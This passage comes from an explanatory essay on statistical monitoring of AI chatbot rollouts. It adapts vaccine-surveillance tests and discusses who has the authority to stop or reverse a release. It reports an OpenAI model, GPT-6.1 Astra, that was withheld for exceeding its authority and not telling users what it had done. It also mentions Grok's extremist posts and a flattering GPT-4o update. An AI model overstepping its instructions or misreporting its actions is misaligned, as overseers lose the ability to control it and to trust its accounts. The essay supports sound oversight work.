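Vaccine regulators have faced the same problem. In late 1998, US doctors began giving infants RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. Formal studies put the risk in the two weeks after a dose at more than 20 times the normal rate. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) reports that more than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine before the manufacturer withdrew it. Researchers later ran a weekly sequential test on old medical records, as if the data were arriving live, and found the problem fairly easily.

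The US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors the health records of more than nine million people, adopted weekly testing in 2005. While developing the method, its researchers tested one vaccine for both a doubling of risk and a 20% rise, and got opposite results. The score above can also give opposite results depending on the size of the increase it is designed to detect. If a harm has truly risen by 20%, the score for a doubling falls by an average of 0.17 for every case expected at the normal rate, because the data fit no change better than a doubling. A score designed for a 20% rise would increase on average, but would take about 3.2 million turns to reach the line at ln 20.

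The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with MaxSPRT, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. It compares the normal rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best, so nobody has to guess the size of the rise in advance. When *k* is greater than *μ*, the score is

*k* ln(*k*/*μ*) − (*k* − *μ*),

or 5.16 for 36 cases against 20 expected. Choosing the best fit inflates the score, so the stopping line has to be higher too. Analysts calculate it before monitoring begins, from the acceptable false-alarm rate, the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains.

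MaxSPRT does not correct errors in the baseline rate. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that the Poisson version treats this rate as known without error. In the Datalink's early trials, better record-keeping raised the number of recorded seizures over time, which made a newer whooping cough vaccine look more dangerous than the older one. After the researchers corrected for the trend, the newer vaccine looked like the safer one.

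The researchers also treated an alarm as a reason to investigate. Weekly monitoring suggested that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused twice as many seizures as two separate injections. The researchers confirmed the result with further analyses before the authorities recommended separate injections for most young children's first dose. A chatbot developer can usually pause a rollout while it does similar checks.

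### How long developers took to respond

There are few published timelines for AI systems. The ones below cover very different problems, and the Anthropic faults made replies worse but not necessarily harmful.

| Incident | Began | Fixed or reversed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days |
| Anthropic, corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 days |
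| Anthropic, fault in choosing the next word | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days |
| xAI, extremist posts by Grok | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 16 hours |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its authority | Internal tests | Withheld in September 2026 | Before release |

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. By then three faults overlapped, each causing different symptoms on different platforms. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase with the change.

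Anthropic's tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong. To find the routing fault, engineers would have had to compare requests by the server that handled them, and to do that for every recent change to the system. Comparing the new model with the old one would not have revealed the fault, because the model had not changed.

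One of the faults came from a repair. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely next word. The following August, they rewrote the code they thought responsible and removed the workaround, exposing a deeper bug that the workaround had hidden. They never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

xAI's chatbot Grok failed much more visibly. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on the social network X. In its public apology, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot, not the underlying language model, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The update was active for 16 hours. A release policy that covered only new weights would have missed both this update and Anthropic's faults.

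OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer received it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said a model that persists when it meets an obstacle is also more likely to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models, so a developer that measured only completed tasks might have released it. OpenAI's statement gave no failure rate or threshold, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short.

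### Expert judgement and the authority to stop

A team can combine a statistical alarm with an expert's suspicion using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of a problem by the likelihood ratio. Suppose one update in 20 doubles the rate of a harm and the rest leave it unchanged. If a team sees 36 cases when it would expect 20 with no change, the likelihood ratio is about 141, and the probability that this update has doubled the rate rises from 5% to 88%. With 30 cases, the ratio is about 2.2 and the probability rises only to 10%.

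If experienced testers have already complained about the same behaviour, the team might start from 50% instead. The 30 cases then raise the probability to 69%, and most people would want to pause. LinkedIn's method similarly includes prior risk, which staff rate in two or three broad categories. The team should record its starting estimate before it sees the live results, so that whoever most wants to launch can't choose one afterwards to justify launching.

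Companies differ in who or what can act on an alarm. At LinkedIn, reliability engineers and other staff approve the plan for an automated release, and software then widens or holds the release according to the data. Netflix's tests alert the developers. CBS News reports OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but not who made the decision.

It seems sensible to make a rollout easier to stop than to restart. An engineer on duty could pause it as soon as the score crosses the agreed threshold, without calling a meeting, since a mistaken pause delays the update by only a few hours. Someone outside the product team would have to approve restarting it, because people who have spent months on an update may find reasons to discount an alarm, as OpenAI discounted testers' doubts about its flattering GPT-4o update.

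### What a reversal costs

Reversing an update takes time even after the developer has decided to do it. The GPT-4o rollback took about a day. Anthropic started rolling out its routing fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform and Google's on 16 September, and on Amazon's on 18 September. The developer also has to pay to keep the old version ready to run, as it does with a holdout group.

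Reversing an update brings back the old version's faults. Suppose an update adds 5 replies per 100,000 that confirm a delusion but removes 20 per 100,000 that invent facts. Reversing it would increase the total number of bad replies. Reversal may still be right, because confirming a delusion is usually worse than inventing a fact, but the team needs to compare the two harms before deciding. It may be able to avoid the choice by sending conversations that show signs of delusion to the old version and keeping the update for the rest.

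### Weighting thresholds by severity

A team that uses the same stopping threshold for every harm treats flattery and assistance with suicide as equally urgent. A severity-weighted system sets a lower threshold for more serious harms, so the team stops the rollout on weaker evidence. The table shows how this affects the Poisson test when the normal rate would have produced 20 cases.

| Stopping line | Highest false-alarm rate | Cases needed to stop |
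|---|---|---|
| ln 100 = 4.61 | 1% | 36 |
| ln 20 = 3.00 | 5% | 34 |
| ln 5 = 1.61 | 20% | 32 |
| ln 2 = 0.69 | 50% | 30 |

If the rate of harm has doubled, lowering the alarm threshold from ln 20 to ln 5 raises the alarm about 72,000 turns sooner, which prevents an average of 3.6 extra harmful replies. That hardly justifies up to four times as many false stops when the harm is flattery, but it easily does when each reply could contribute to a death. For a much rarer harm, the lower threshold would prevent the same number of replies, but the team would get the alarm weeks earlier.

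The main objection is that false alarms add up when a developer tracks many harms at once. Suppose it tracks 20, with a 20% false-alarm rate for the five most serious and 1% for the other 15. If the tests are independent, the chance that a harmless update sets off at least one alarm is as high as 72%. A company that released five harmless updates a year could stop three or four of them. Staff would soon learn to expect false alarms, as Lindon and colleagues warn, and might dismiss a real alarm.

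This objection is strong if every alarm reverses the release, but much weaker if an alarm for a grave harm only freezes the rollout at its current size while people read the flagged replies. The example has 32 flagged replies, which a few trained reviewers could read in an afternoon. They might find that the grader has misclassified a new style of reply, or that several cases came from one user. If they confirm the cases, the team can return to the old version immediately or collect more data at the current stage, depending on how bad the replies are. For the worst harms, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, one confirmed case is reason enough to stop, even without a score.
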